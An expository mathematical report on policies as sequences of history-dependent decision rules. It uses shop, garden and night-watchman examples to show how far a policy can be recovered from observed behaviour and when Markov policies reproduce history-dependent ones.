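# Policies as sequences of history-dependent decision rules: how far a policy specifies an agent's behaviour

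## Histories, decision rules and policies

In the mathematical study of sequential decisions, a policy completely specifies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, chooses its actions. It consists of decision rules, one for each moment of choice. In the general case, each rule takes as input everything the agent may have seen and done by then, and gives an action or a probability for each available action. Operations research (the applied mathematics of stores, queues and production lines) uses the concept, as do economics, control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

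A policy's decision rules can depend on the history in any way, so a single policy can describe an agent that learns, retaliates or waits for a signal. It is less obvious how far a policy determines what the agent will do, or how much of the policy an observer could infer by watching the agent, and answering either question first requires exact definitions.

### The loop of observation and action

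A "decision epoch" is a point in time at which a decision maker observes the situation and then acts. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the term with a retailer's nightly stock order. For example, a shopkeeper might sell flour by the sack from a shelf that holds three sacks. Her decision epochs fall at midnight, when she counts the sacks left after the day's sales and places an order that arrives before opening time.

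Write o_t for the agent's observation at its t-th decision and a_t for the action it then takes. The history at that decision is the full record so far:

h_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., a_{t-1}, o_t)

A history ends with an observation because the agent observes before it chooses. If the shopkeeper counts one sack on the first night and orders one, counts none on the second night and orders three, and counts two on the third, her history is h_3 = (1, 1, 0, 3, 2). The history omits sales because they can be calculated from the counts and orders. She opened with two sacks on the first day and had none at midnight, so she sold two; the next day she sold one. Puterman and Chan likewise leave past rewards out of the history because they can be reconstructed from the states and actions.

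The environment determines the probability of the next observation, given the history and the latest action. Suppose daily demand for flour is zero, one, two or three sacks, each with probability 1/4 regardless of what happened on earlier days, and customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere. Tonight's count and tonight's order then determine the probabilities for tomorrow's count. The count is therefore a state as Puterman and Chan define it, which is information that, together with the chosen action, fully specifies the transition probabilities and the rewards. The shopkeeper sees this state directly, so in her case o_t = s_t.

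Other agents cannot fully observe the state. In *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes*, Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues (2025) work through the care of a cancer patient whose disease shows in the level of a biomarker. The doctor measures the level only at intervals, and the measurements may contain errors. Because the doctor does not know the true level, a treatment rule has to use the patient's history as its input.

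### Decision rules

A decision rule covers a single decision point. In general, it is a function d_t(a | h_t) that gives the probability of choosing action a after history h_t. Puterman and Chan classify rules by the information they use and by how they select actions. A Markovian rule uses only the current state, while a history-dependent rule may use any part of the history. A deterministic rule selects one action, while a randomised rule assigns probabilities to actions. These two distinctions are independent, so there are four classes of rule, and the shopkeeper could use a rule from any of them.

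| | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| **Markovian** | With no sack or one sack left, fill the shelf; otherwise order nothing. | With no sack or one sack left, toss a coin between filling the shelf and ordering nothing; otherwise order nothing. |
| **History-dependent** | If the shelf has ever been empty at midnight, bring the stock up to three; otherwise bring it up to two. | If the shelf has ever been empty at midnight, toss a coin between a target of two and a target of three; otherwise aim for two. |

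History-dependent randomised rules include all the other classes, because a deterministic rule is a randomised rule that puts all the probability on one action, and a Markovian rule is a history-dependent rule that ignores everything in the history except the current state. In every class, the current state determines which actions are available. Two histories that both end with two sacks on the shelf may lead to different orders, but neither can lead to an order for three more, because they would not fit.

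The gap between the Markovian and the history-dependent classes is enormous even in this tiny shop. With an empty shelf she has four possible orders (zero to three sacks), with one sack left she has three, then two, then one. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 deterministic Markovian rules for any given night. By the second night there are ten possible combinations of first count and first order, each of which may precede any of four new counts, hence 40 histories. The number of deterministic history-dependent rules for that night is 24 to the tenth power, about 63 trillion. (Some of the 40 could never occur in a real shop, such as a midnight count of three after a morning stock of two. Puterman and Chan's set of histories contains every sequence of states and available actions, possible or not.)

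### Policies

A policy is a sequence of decision rules, π = (d_1, d_2, ...), with one rule for each decision point. A policy has the same class as its rules, so the four classes of rule give four classes of policy. The widest is the class of history-dependent randomised policies.

A stationary policy is a Markov policy that uses the same decision rule d every time, written π = (d, d, ...). The shopkeeper follows a stationary policy if, every night of the year, she fills the shelf if she has at most one sack left. If she does the same but orders nothing on Saturdays, her policy is still Markov, because each night's rule depends only on the count, but it is no longer stationary. Puterman and Chan observe that a policy can also be both history-dependent and stationary. One that always compares tonight's count with last night's would probably qualify. They regard such policies as edge cases and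 reserve "stationary" for Markov policies, as this report does.

Much of the theory of optimal decisions shows when an optimal policy can be found without searching the widest class, that of history-dependent randomised policies. Puterman and Chan define an optimal policy as one that does at least as well as every policy in that class. They report that for problems with a finite horizon it is enough to search Markovian deterministic policies, and that for infinite horizons a stationary deterministic policy is optimal under several common criteria. A Markovian deterministic policy for one week in the flour shop fits in a table with 28 entries, four counts for each of seven nights. A history-dependent table for the same week needs 4,444,444 entries, and each further night multiplies the number of histories by ten. But these theorems concern attainable reward, and two policies that earn the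 same amount can still prescribe quite different conduct, which matters when asking what a policy specifies.

### One function in place of a sequence

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on agents in almost any kind of environment, Leike (2016) defines a policy as a single function that takes any finite history and returns a probability distribution over actions. This is equivalent to defining a policy as a sequence of decision rules, because every history has exactly one length and so falls under exactly one decision rule.

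Let H_t be the set of all histories up to the t-th decision, and let H be the union of H_1, H_2 and so on. A history with t observations belongs only to H_t. A sequence of rules d_1, d_2 and so on therefore defines a single function π on H by π(a | h) = d_t(a | h), where t is the number of observations in h. This function is well defined because only one rule applies to each history. Conversely, a function π on H defines a sequence of rules, where d_t is the restriction of π to H_t. Each construction reverses the other.

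(Leike's histories begin with an action where the ones above begin with an observation, and they include rewards. A blank opening observation, and a reward written into each later one, bring the two formats into line.)

A policy, as a single function of the history, stays fixed even when the agent's behaviour changes over time. A shopkeeper who orders cautiously in her first month and boldly afterwards follows one fixed function, because the length of the history determines the date. A function of the state alone, however, gives the same order whenever the stock count is two, whether on the third night or the fortieth. A Markov policy may prescribe different orders on those nights, so it is a function of the state and the time. It reduces to a function of the state only when it is stationary.

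### What "Markov" describes

In the term "Markov decision process", "Markov" describes the transitions and rewards, which depend on the past only through the current state and action. It does not require the agent to choose actions from the current state alone. Puterman and Chan therefore warn against inferring from the name that the agent must generate a Markov chain, a random process in which the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one.

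The history-dependent deterministic rule from the table shows the difference. Our shopkeeper brings the stock up to two until the first midnight on which she finds the shelf empty, and up to three from then on. Compare two possible records on the third night:

- (1, 1, 0, 3, 2): the shelf was empty on the second night, so she now orders one sack and opens with three.
- (1, 1, 1, 1, 2): the shelf has never been empty, so she orders nothing and opens with two.

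Both records have a current count of two. On the first, the probability of counting three sacks the following midnight is 1/4, the chance of a day without customers. On the second, it is zero. The nightly counts therefore do not form a Markov chain, although the shop is an ordinary Markov decision process. The past affects the next count only through her choice of how many sacks to order. With two sacks left and one on order, the probability of counting three is 1/4 whatever came before. If she had used a Markovian policy, deterministic or randomised, the counts would have formed a Markov chain.

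Adding whether the shelf has ever been empty to the description of the state would restore the Markov property, but this fact doesn't affect what customers buy or what she earns from a given order. She has to remember it, so it belongs to the agent's memory (its agent state) rather than to the state of the environment. Learning depends on memory to a greater extent. Leike remarks that learning agents are not Markov, since what they do depends on more of their experience than the latest observation.

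### Names and origins

Terminology varies between fields. Game theorists call a policy a strategy. Wikipedia's *Strategy (game theory)* distinguishes a strategy, which covers every situation that might arise in a game, from a move, which is one action at one point in the game. Leike equates an agent with a player, a deterministic policy with a pure strategy, and a stochastic policy with a mixed strategy. The last pairing is inexact, because many game theorists reserve "mixed" for a single random draw among pure strategies before play starts, and say "behavioural" when the player randomises separately at each move.

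Reinforcement learning researchers use "agent" and "policy" in different ways. Leike, who builds on the work of Marcus Hutter, uses "policy" for the function on histories and usually does not distinguish it from the agent. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) call this function the "agent" and note that it is equivalent to what others define as a history-based policy. They use "policy" for a function from the contents of the agent's memory to probabilities over actions. Here "policy" always means the function on histories.

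The idea of a complete plan of play is older than either usage. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, trace their theory of "games of strategy" to work that von Neumann did in 1928 and again in 1940–41. The mathematician Richard Bellman brought "policy" into the theory of sequential decisions. In a September 1953 lecture, published as *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954), he at first defined a policy as "a sequence of decisions", meaning a list of acts. A page later he argued that such a list demands too much information, and that it is enough to have a general prescription that determines the decision at any stage from the current state of the system.

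Bellman allowed both views for a deterministic process. If the shopkeeper knew every future sale, she could write out a month of orders in advance and lose nothing. When sales are random, she can lose by doing this, because a fixed list takes no account of what she finds on the shelf. Bellman judged enumerating sequences virtually impossible in that case. Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* describes a simple problem close to the flour shop, in which someone observes a system with finitely many states, perhaps once a day, and then chooses from a finite set of actions. Ogawara, who adopted Blackwell's notation for special kinds of policy, defined a policy as a sequence of decision functions that take the current state as input. The definition used here lets those functions take the whole history instead.

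### Three things called behaviour

"Behaviour" is the most slippery word in the subject, since it can refer to three different objects.

It may mean one run, the sequence of observations and actions that actually occurred, such as the shopkeeper's ledger for March. A run is weak evidence about a policy, because two shopkeepers with different rules can finish the month with identical ledgers if neither meets a situation in which their rules differ.

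Behaviour may also mean the trajectory distribution, which is the probability of each possible history when a given policy meets a given environment. Puterman and Chan point out that, given the transition probabilities, a policy and a probability distribution over starting states completely determine this distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive actions and observations gives the probability of each history. The distribution depends on both the policy and the environment, so if the shopkeeper moves to a busier street and keeps her policy, the probabilities of her possible ledgers change.

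An agent's behaviour may also mean its disposition, which is what it would do after every possible history, including those that never occur. If the cautious shopkeeper counts one sack on her first night, she orders one. She never orders two, so her ledger cannot begin (1, 2) on any street. Her policy still specifies an order of three sacks after the history (1, 2, 0).

Authors switch between these senses without saying so. When Leike writes that an agent's behaviour "is given by a policy", "behaviour" must mean the disposition, because the policy covers every possible situation. Abel and colleagues measure an agent's behaviour by the smallest number of memory states needed to reproduce it across the futures that could occur in a particular environment. Their measure leaves out part of the disposition, such as the shopkeeper's order after (1, 2, 0), which counts as behaviour in Leike's sense.

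## A two-step decision process: from policy to behaviour and back

A history-dependent policy can first differ from a Markov policy at the second decision, because at the first the history contains only the initial observation. The smallest interesting case therefore has two states, two actions and two decisions. This case is small enough to list every policy and see how much of each can be inferred from the trajectory distribution.

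Suppose a gardener looks after a potted plant for a weekend. Each morning she finds the soil dry (D) or moist (M), and she either pours water (P) or leaves the plant alone (L). On Saturday, dry and moist soil are equally likely. If she pours on Saturday, the soil will be moist on Sunday with probability 3/4. If she leaves the plant alone, that probability is 1/4 after a dry Saturday and 1/2 after a moist one. The soil can therefore be dry or moist on Saturday, and either state can follow on Sunday whatever she found and did the day before.

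### Counting the policies

Saturday has two possible histories, (D) and (M), so there are four deterministic rules for that morning. A Markov rule for Sunday also has two possible inputs, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 deterministic Markov policies. A history-dependent rule for Sunday has eight possible inputs, since the first observation, the first action and the second observation can each take two values. That gives 2^8 = 256 rules for Sunday and 4 × 256 = 1,024 deterministic policies.

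The same product appears in the *Policies* section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by Poole and Mackworth. Their agent learns whether there is a report of a possible fire, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call for help. It has four possible rules for checking and 2^8 for calling.

One of the gardener's 1,024 policies is to water dry soil on Saturday, and to water on Sunday only if the soil has been dry on both mornings. Written out in full, it has ten entries:

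| History | Action | Probability of reaching the history |
|---|---|---|
| (D) | P | 1/2 |
| (M) | L | 1/2 |
| (D, P, D) | P | 1/8 |
| (D, P, M) | L | 3/8 |
| (D, L, D) | P | 0 |
| (D, L, M) | L | 0 |
| (M, P, D) | L | 0 |
| (M, P, M) | L | 0 |
| (M, L, D) | L | 1/4 |
| (M, L, M) | L | 1/4 |

The policy is not Markov. On a dry Sunday she pours if Saturday was dry and leaves the pot alone if Saturday was moist.

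### From policy to behaviour

The probabilities in the table come from multiplication. For any policy and any environment, the probability that a run begins with given observations and actions is

P(o_1, a_1, ..., o_t, a_t) = p(o_1) · d_1(a_1 | h_1) · p(o_2 | h_1, a_1) · d_2(a_2 | h_2) · ... · p(o_t | h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) · d_t(a_t | h_t)

where p stands for the environment's probabilities and d for the policy's. In the garden, the run (D, P, M, L) has probability 1/2 × 1 × 3/4 × 1 = 3/8. Of the sixteen conceivable weekends, this policy gives positive probability to four, and their probabilities (1/8, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/4) add up to one.

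Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, write the probability of a history h as Π(h) · L(h), where Π(h) is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions in h and L(h) is the product of the environment's probabilities for the observations. This factorisation still holds when the environment has hidden states. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, computes the probability of a history by summing over all the sequences of hidden states that could have produced it. The agent's choices depend only on its past observations and actions, so Π(h) is the same in every term and can be factored out of the sum.

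### Runs without an end

Over a weekend, the probability of each run can be found by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Now suppose that the gardener keeps the pot forever and tosses a fair coin each morning to decide whether to pour. Every infinite run then has probability zero, because its first t actions have probability (1/2)^t, which approaches zero as t grows. The probabilities of single runs therefore cannot give the probability of an event such as "after some morning she never pours again".

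The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved in 1949, fills this gap. The theorem starts from a distribution for the first step and, for every later step, a distribution that may depend on everything so far. Exactly one probability distribution over infinite runs then agrees with the multiplication formula at every finite length.

In *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, Marion (2025) proves the theorem and describes how he checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. The proof starts with the events that are settled after finitely many steps, and the formula already gives their probabilities. To extend these probabilities to all other events, one must show that if a sequence of events, each settled after finitely many steps, shrinks and no run belongs to every event in it, their probabilities fall to zero.

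Suppose instead that they stayed above some positive number ε. Then there would be a first step after which the conditional probabilities of all the events were still at least ε, then a second step with the same property, and so on. These steps form an infinite run. Each event is settled after finitely many steps, so its conditional probability at that point is either zero or one, and since it is at least ε, it must be one. The run therefore belongs to every event, which contradicts the assumption that the events have no run in common.

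The theorem suits agents because its steps can alternate between two sources. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) applies it to a chain of queries and responses in which each query depends on what came before. A policy and an environment take turns in the same way. RL Theory's lecture *The Fundamental Theorem* uses it to show that every policy has a unique trajectory distribution in a finite Markov decision process.

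By uniqueness, two policies that give the same probability to every finite history also give the same probability to every event that concerns infinite runs. Observing an agent's behaviour forever therefore cannot distinguish between them.

### From behaviour back to policy

Now suppose an observer knows the trajectory distribution and wants the policy. Let P(h) be the probability that a run begins with h, and P(h, a) the probability that it begins with h followed by action a. The multiplication formula gives P(h, a) = P(h) · d_t(a | h), and so

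d_t(a | h) = P(h, a) / P(h), wherever P(h) > 0.

If the gardener waters the pot on only two of every three weekends that begin (D, P, D), that history has probability 1/8 and the run (D, P, D, P) has probability 1/12. Dividing the second probability by the first recovers the watering frequency of 2/3. The observer can do this without knowing how the weather behaves, because the environment's factors appear in both probabilities and cancel. Where P(h) is zero, however, the formula gives 0/0, and any decision rule for h is consistent with the distribution.

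Researchers use the same construction for systems with a continuum of states, such as temperatures or positions. In these systems, every individual history may have probability zero, so the simple ratio can't be used. Yu (2022), in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*, uses the conditional distribution of the action given the history. The trajectory distribution determines this conditional distribution except on a set of histories with total probability zero. The conditional distribution can fail to be a permissible rule only on such a set, and where it does, Yu substitutes the rule of an arbitrary stationary policy.

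Yu's proof also shows that a distribution over runs comes from some policy exactly when it puts all its probability on available actions and its next-state probabilities match the environment's. In the garden example, no policy produces a distribution in which dry soil turns moist only half the time after being watered.

Estimating an agent's trajectory distribution takes many runs in which the agent starts afresh. Histories grow longer with every step, so none can occur twice in one run, and an observer of a single run sees at most one choice from each rule. If the gardener forgets each weekend before the next, an observer needs between ten and eleven weekends on average to see all four of her possible runs. If she remembers, the weekends form one long history, and her choice on the second Saturday may depend on the first.

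### 1,024 policies, 64 behaviours

Any deterministic policy would produce zeros in the gardener's table, as hers does. It selects one action on a dry Saturday, so the two Sunday histories that contain the other action cannot occur. The same is true of a moist Saturday. Every deterministic policy therefore reaches only four of the eight Sunday histories.

The entries for the unreached histories do not affect the trajectory distribution. There are 2^4 = 16 ways to fill them in, and division recovers the other six entries exactly from the distribution, so each distribution comes from exactly 16 policies. The 1,024 policies thus produce 1,024 / 16 = 64 distinct trajectory distributions.

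Both soil states can occur on both mornings whatever the gardener does, so her runs reveal all four entries of a Markov policy, and the 16 deterministic Markov policies have 16 different distributions. An observer who knew that her policy was Markov could therefore identify it completely. But the observer could not learn that it was Markov from her behaviour alone, because each of these distributions also fits 15 policies that are not Markov.

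The part of a policy that behaviour does not reveal grows quickly with the number of decisions. With a third morning, there are 2^42 deterministic policies (over four trillion) but only 2^14 = 16,384 trajectory distributions. On the tenth morning, a deterministic policy can reach only one in 512 of that morning's histories, though it has an entry for each of them.

Game theorists have long known this pattern. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019) cites Harold Kuhn's theorem that two strategies lead to the same outcome, whatever the other players do, exactly when they leave the same information sets reachable and make the same choices there. An information set is a group of positions that the player cannot tell apart when choosing. For a player who remembers everything, it corresponds to a history. Each class of equivalent strategies is called a "reduced strategy", and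 the gardener has 64 of them.

*Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem* (2026) defines a reduced strategy as one restricted to the positions it can reach, and describes it as containing exactly the information relevant to playing the game. That is correct if "playing" means producing outcomes from the start of the game. But a reduced strategy omits what the player would do after departing from it, which can matter when people reason about threats in repeated games. *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure* (2019) takes the reduced strategy as its basic object and notes that it corresponds to what the economist Ariel Rubinstein called a "plan of action".

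### The general result

The argument from the garden extends to any number of decisions, and to randomised policies. Assume finitely many observations and actions, and an environment whose probabilities depend only on the history and the latest action. Recall that a policy rules out a history if the history contains an action of the agent's own to which the policy gave probability zero. Then:

- If every observation is always possible in the environment, the trajectory distribution determines the policy on every history that the policy does not rule out.
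- No environment of this kind, and no collection of them, reveals anything about the policy on the histories that it does rule out.
- If a policy gives every action positive probability after every history, one environment in which every observation is always possible reveals the policy completely.

The proof uses the factorisation P(h) = Π(h) · L(h). If every observation is always possible, L(h) is positive for every history, so P(h) is zero only when Π(h) is zero. The reachable histories are then exactly those that the policy does not rule out, and for each one the observer can calculate d_t(a | h) = P(h, a) / P(h).

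For the negative claim, suppose two policies π and π' agree on every history that π does not rule out. Consider a run of each policy, of any finite length, in any environment of the kind described.

1. Suppose π gives positive probability to each action in the run. Then π rules out none of the histories along the way, so π' has the same action probabilities at every step. The environment's factors are the same too, and the two products are equal.
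2. Suppose π gives some action in the run probability zero, and look at the first such action. Up to that point π has not ruled out the history, so π' agrees with it there and also gives the action probability zero. Both products are zero.

The two policies therefore give every finite run the same probability, so by the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem they have the same distribution over infinite runs. Since the environment was arbitrary, testing the policies in more environments cannot distinguish them. If a policy always gives every action positive probability, it rules out no history, so the exception never applies, which proves the last claim.

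Recovering the complete policy may still take a lot of data. If the gardener departs from her Saturday rule one time in a thousand, the history (D, L, D) has probability 1/2 × 1/1000 × 3/4, so it occurs about once in 2,700 weekends. An observer would see what she does next roughly once every fifty years.

The count of 64 distinct behaviours depends on every observation always being possible. Suppose instead that the agent in the fire example can see smoke only if it checks. After either kind of report, it then has two possible histories at which to decide whether to call if it checks, and one if it doesn't. This gives it 4 + 2 = 6 ways to behave for each report, and so 6 × 6 = 36 distinct behaviours. The policy still specifies whether the agent would call if it saw smoke without checking, but its behaviour wouldn't show this unless smoke could drift into the room.

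In the flour shop, the same distinction separates two kinds of missing history. The cautious shopkeeper's own policy rules out (1, 2, 0). The history (1, 1, 3) is missing only because two sacks in the morning do not become three by midnight, and it could occur if customers sometimes returned flour. Abel and colleagues define an agent's "realizable" histories for a pair of agent and environment, so their set excludes both histories.

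The result still assumes that the environment depends only on the history and the actions, so it doesn't cover a predictor that can inspect the policy itself, like the one in Newcomb's problem.

### When a policy is equivalent to its behaviour

Whether a policy is equivalent to its behaviour depends on which of the three senses of behaviour we mean. For the gardener, the number of deterministic policies that fit the evidence measures the difference.

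| Meaning of "behaviour" | Policies that fit | Is the policy equivalent to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her disposition: what she would do after each of the ten histories | 1 | Yes, by definition |
| Her trajectory distribution in this garden | 16 | Yes, except on histories that her policy rules out |
| One run, such as (D, P, M, L) | 256 | No |

The claim needs no proof for the disposition, which is the same function as the policy. For the trajectory distribution, the claim holds without exception if the policy gives every action positive probability, but it needs a larger exception if the environment makes some observations impossible. The claim fails for the single run because the run shows only two of the ten entries.

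*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) states that, once the policy and the starting distribution are fixed, the probability measure over paths completely characterises the behaviour of the process. That is true of the process under control, but authors can easily make the mistake of concluding that the measure also characterises the controller. It does not, because 15 other gardeners have the same measure.

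### Testing an agent on chosen histories

A tester can present an agent with a past that never happened, which no environment can do, but only if the tester can replace the agent's record. If the policy is a computer program that takes the record as its input, anyone can run it on (D, L, D) and see which action it returns. This is harder with a person. If the gardener is shown a false diary entry for Saturday, she may remember what she really did, and her actual history then includes reading the false entry.

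Let K be the set of histories that the tester tries. Two policies are equivalent relative to K if they give the same action probabilities after every history in K. For the gardener, each test of a deterministic policy halves the number of candidates, so six tests leave 16 policies and ten leave one. If decisions continue without end, every finite K leaves infinitely many candidates. To conclude anything about untested histories, the tester has to assume some connection between them and the tested ones, for example that the policy is Markov. Four tests would then be enough for the gardener, one for each soil state on each morning. A single test of a randomised policy shows only one action, so the tester must repeat it to estimate the probabilities.

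Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, develops a graded version for reinforcement learning agents with memory. A "probe" is an interaction that puts the agent's memory into some condition. The tester then presents a fixed observation and records the distribution of actions. The distance between two policies is the largest difference between their responses across the set of probes, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. Policies count as equivalent if this distance is at most ε.

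Galozy applies the same measure within a single policy by comparing its responses after two different probes. Suppose the probes are a dry Saturday and a moist Saturday, and the fixed observation is dry soil on Sunday. The gardener from the table always pours after one probe and never after the other, so her distance is 2, the maximum. A gardener who pours whenever the soil is dry has a distance of 0.

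In Galozy's experiment in a gridworld, a simulated maze of squares, an agent could make a small detour to learn which of two goals held the reward. When one goal held it 90 per cent of the time, a policy that skipped the detour and headed for that goal earned a high return, although its distance was 0. When the tester reversed the odds, that policy's return fell sharply, while the return of the policy that made the detour stayed stable. Two probes thus revealed a difference between the policies that was not apparent from reward under the usual conditions.

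The experiment is deliberately minimal. The definition averages over the memory states that a probe may produce, so two policies can match on average and still differ after particular histories. When ε is above zero, the term "equivalence" is also loose, because one policy can lie within ε of a second and the second within ε of a third, while the first and third are up to 2ε apart.

### Environments that look alike under a policy

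The agent and the environment play symmetric roles in the product Π(h) · L(h), so an observer who knows the trajectory distribution can also recover the environment's probabilities, using p(o | h, a) = P(h, a, o) / P(h, a) wherever P(h, a) is positive. If the agent never takes action a after history h, then P(h, a) is zero and the distribution does not determine p(o | h, a).

A second garden differs from the first only in that dry soil left alone on Saturday turns moist with probability 3/4 instead of 1/4. The gardener from the table always waters dry soil on Saturday, so her four runs have the same probabilities in both gardens. An observer who starts out thinking the two gardens equally likely will still think so after watching her for a thousand weekends.

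Murjani and Patel prove this in general. If two candidate environments give the same likelihood to every history that a policy can generate, then the odds between them never change, however much data the policy produces. This can happen even if the policy visits every state, as they show with a counterexample. Their agent stands in a T-shaped maze and can wait or run. In one model, the environment retains the first cue, left or right, and reveals it when the agent runs. In the other, running produces a random answer. If the agent always waits, the first model enters each of its two cue-holding states with probability 1/2, but the agent never gets evidence about which model is correct.

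Two models are indistinguishable under a policy if and only if the policy has probability zero of ever reaching a history and then taking an action whose next observation the models predict differently. Murjani and Patel turn this condition into an algorithm that also identifies the missing experiment, which in the maze is to run. On 3,700 pairs of models, its results matched a brute-force comparison of histories up to a fixed length. However, the algorithm requires two candidate models as input and cannot determine whether a third would fit the data as well.

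Some environments remain indistinguishable under every policy. In Armstrong's example, an agent chooses once between two actions, each of which leads to one of two outcomes with probability 1/2. In one version, a separate coin toss determines the outcome of each action. In another, a single toss determines both, so the two actions would either both give their first outcome or both give their second. The agent sees even odds in either version, whatever its policy. Two agents facing the same tosses, one taking each action, could tell the versions apart over many trials, because separate tosses would pair the first outcome of one action with the second outcome of the other in half of the trials, while a single toss never would. Armstrong calls environments "counterfactually equivalent" only if they also match under this kind of comparison.

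## One coin toss repeated, or a new toss at every step: what Markov policies can reproduce

A night watchman guards a site with a front gate (F) and a back gate (B), and can stand at only one each night. Nothing about the site changes from night to night, so this environment has one state and two actions. Under the single-toss policy, he tosses a fair coin on the first night to choose a gate and stands at that gate every night. Under the nightly-toss policy, he tosses the coin again each night to choose that night's gate.

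On any one night, both policies put him at the front gate with probability 1/2. But a burglar who sees him on the first night can predict all his later nights under the single-toss policy and learns nothing about them under the nightly-toss policy. The difference also affects his pay. Suppose the owner gives him one coin for each night at the front gate, the colder of the two.

| Over ten nights | Single toss | New toss every night |
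|---|---|---|
| Probability of F on each night | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Possible runs | 2 | 1,024 |
| Mean pay | 5 | 5 |
| Variance of pay | 25 | 2.5 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. With a single toss, he earns either nothing or ten coins, each five away from the mean, so the variance is 25. With a new toss each night, the nights are independent, so their variances of 1/4 add up to 2.5 over ten nights.

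The nightly-toss policy is Markov and stationary. The single-toss policy is history-dependent: d_1(F) is 1/2, and from the second night on d_t(F | h_t) is 1 if a_1 was F and 0 if it was B. The watchman doesn't have to remember the coin, because his first action records how it fell. (For agents that remember their whole history, this works for any random choice among plans. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, showed that one policy can always give the process the same probabilities as a random draw made before the start.)

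### A Markov policy with the same probabilities at each moment

The two watchmen illustrate a general theorem. Take a fully observed Markov decision process, any history-dependent policy π and any start state. Then there is a randomised Markov policy π' such that, for every time t, state s and action a,

P'(s_t = s, a_t = a) = P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where P gives the probabilities under π and P' those under π'. The theorem goes back to Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, who considered systems with finitely many states and decisions. It is Theorem 5.5.1 in Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes*.

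The proof constructs the Markov policy explicitly. As Mansour (1999), in *Markovian Policy*, sets it out, the new rule for time t gives each action the probability that it has under π once we know the current state and nothing else about the past:

d'_t(a | s) = P(s_t = s, a_t = a) / P(s_t = s).

Recovering a full policy from its trajectory distribution required dividing by the probability of a whole history. This formula divides by the probability of being in state s at time t, so it pools all the histories that end in s at that time. The new rule averages the old rule over those histories, weighting each by its probability. If π never reaches s at time t, d'_t can be chosen arbitrarily there.

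The watchman has only one state, so pooling gives probability 1/2 every night. The nightly-toss policy is therefore the Markov counterpart of the single-toss policy.

The gardener waters on Saturday if the soil is dry, and on Sunday only if it has been dry on both mornings. Two of her histories end with a dry Sunday. The first, (D, P, D), has probability 1/8, and she pours after it. The second, (M, L, D), has probability 1/4, and she doesn't pour after it. Her Markov counterpart pools these two histories, so it pours on a dry Sunday with probability (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3. Otherwise it follows her rules.

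It remains to prove that the probabilities match at every time, which takes an induction.

1. At t = 1, both policies face the same start state, so the state probabilities agree.
2. Suppose they agree at time t. Under π', the probability of state s and action a is P'(s_t = s) · d'_t(a | s). By assumption the first factor equals P(s_t = s), which cancels the divisor in the definition of d'_t and leaves P(s_t = s, a_t = a). The state-action probabilities therefore agree at time t.
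3. The probability of state s' at time t + 1 is the sum, over all s and a, of the probability of the pair (s, a) at time t times p(s' | s, a). Both factors are the same under the two policies, so the state probabilities agree at time t + 1, and the argument returns to step 2.

Step 3 relies on the Markov property of the environment. Given s_t and a_t, the next state does not depend on the earlier history, so it doesn't matter that π' can pair a state reached through one history with an action the original policy would choose after another. If the agent saw only part of the state, applying the same formula to its latest observation could fail at this step. The start state can be random, as long as its distribution is the same for both policies.

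*Reimagining Demand-Side Management with Mean Field Learning* (2023) does the same calculation but starts from a table of state-action probabilities for each time step rather than from a history-dependent policy. In these tables, the probability of each state equals the total probability flowing into it from the previous step. Dividing each state-action probability by the probability of its state gives a Markov policy with exactly the probabilities in the tables. Any history-dependent policy yields such tables, so the theorem follows.

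*Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* (2023) describes the relation between Markov policies and such tables as one-to-one. This is true only under the convention used in the paper's proof, that a policy gives all actions equal probability at any time step in the states it never reaches at that step. Without this convention, Markov policies that differ only in unreached states have the same tables, just as different history-dependent policies can have the same trajectory distribution.

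### Occupancy measures

The Markov policy in the theorem may need a different rule at every time. When later steps count for less, a single rule can be enough. Let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, by which the weight of each step falls relative to the one before. The occupancy measure of a policy adds up the discounted probabilities of each state-action pair:

ν(s, a) = Σ_t γ^(t-1) · P(s_t = s, a_t = a), for t = 1, 2, ...

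The values of ν sum to 1/(1 − γ). If a run stopped after each step with probability 1 − γ, ν(s, a) would be the expected number of times the agent took action a in state s.

Write ν(s) for the sum of ν(s, a) over the actions. RL Theory gives the matching stationary policy as π'(a | s) = ν(s, a) / ν(s), with an arbitrary choice where ν(s) is zero, and leaves the algebra to the reader. It is short. A visit to s' either happens at the start or follows a visit one step earlier, so

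ν(s') = μ(s') + γ · Σ_{s,a} ν(s, a) · p(s' | s, a),

where μ is the start distribution. Replacing ν(s, a) by ν(s) · π'(a | s) turns this into an equation for the state totals alone. The state totals of π' satisfy the same equation. It has only one solution, because the difference between two solutions, summed in absolute value over the states, could be at most γ times itself and would have to be zero. The two policies therefore have the same state totals and, since π' divides each total among the actions in the right proportions, the same occupancy measure.

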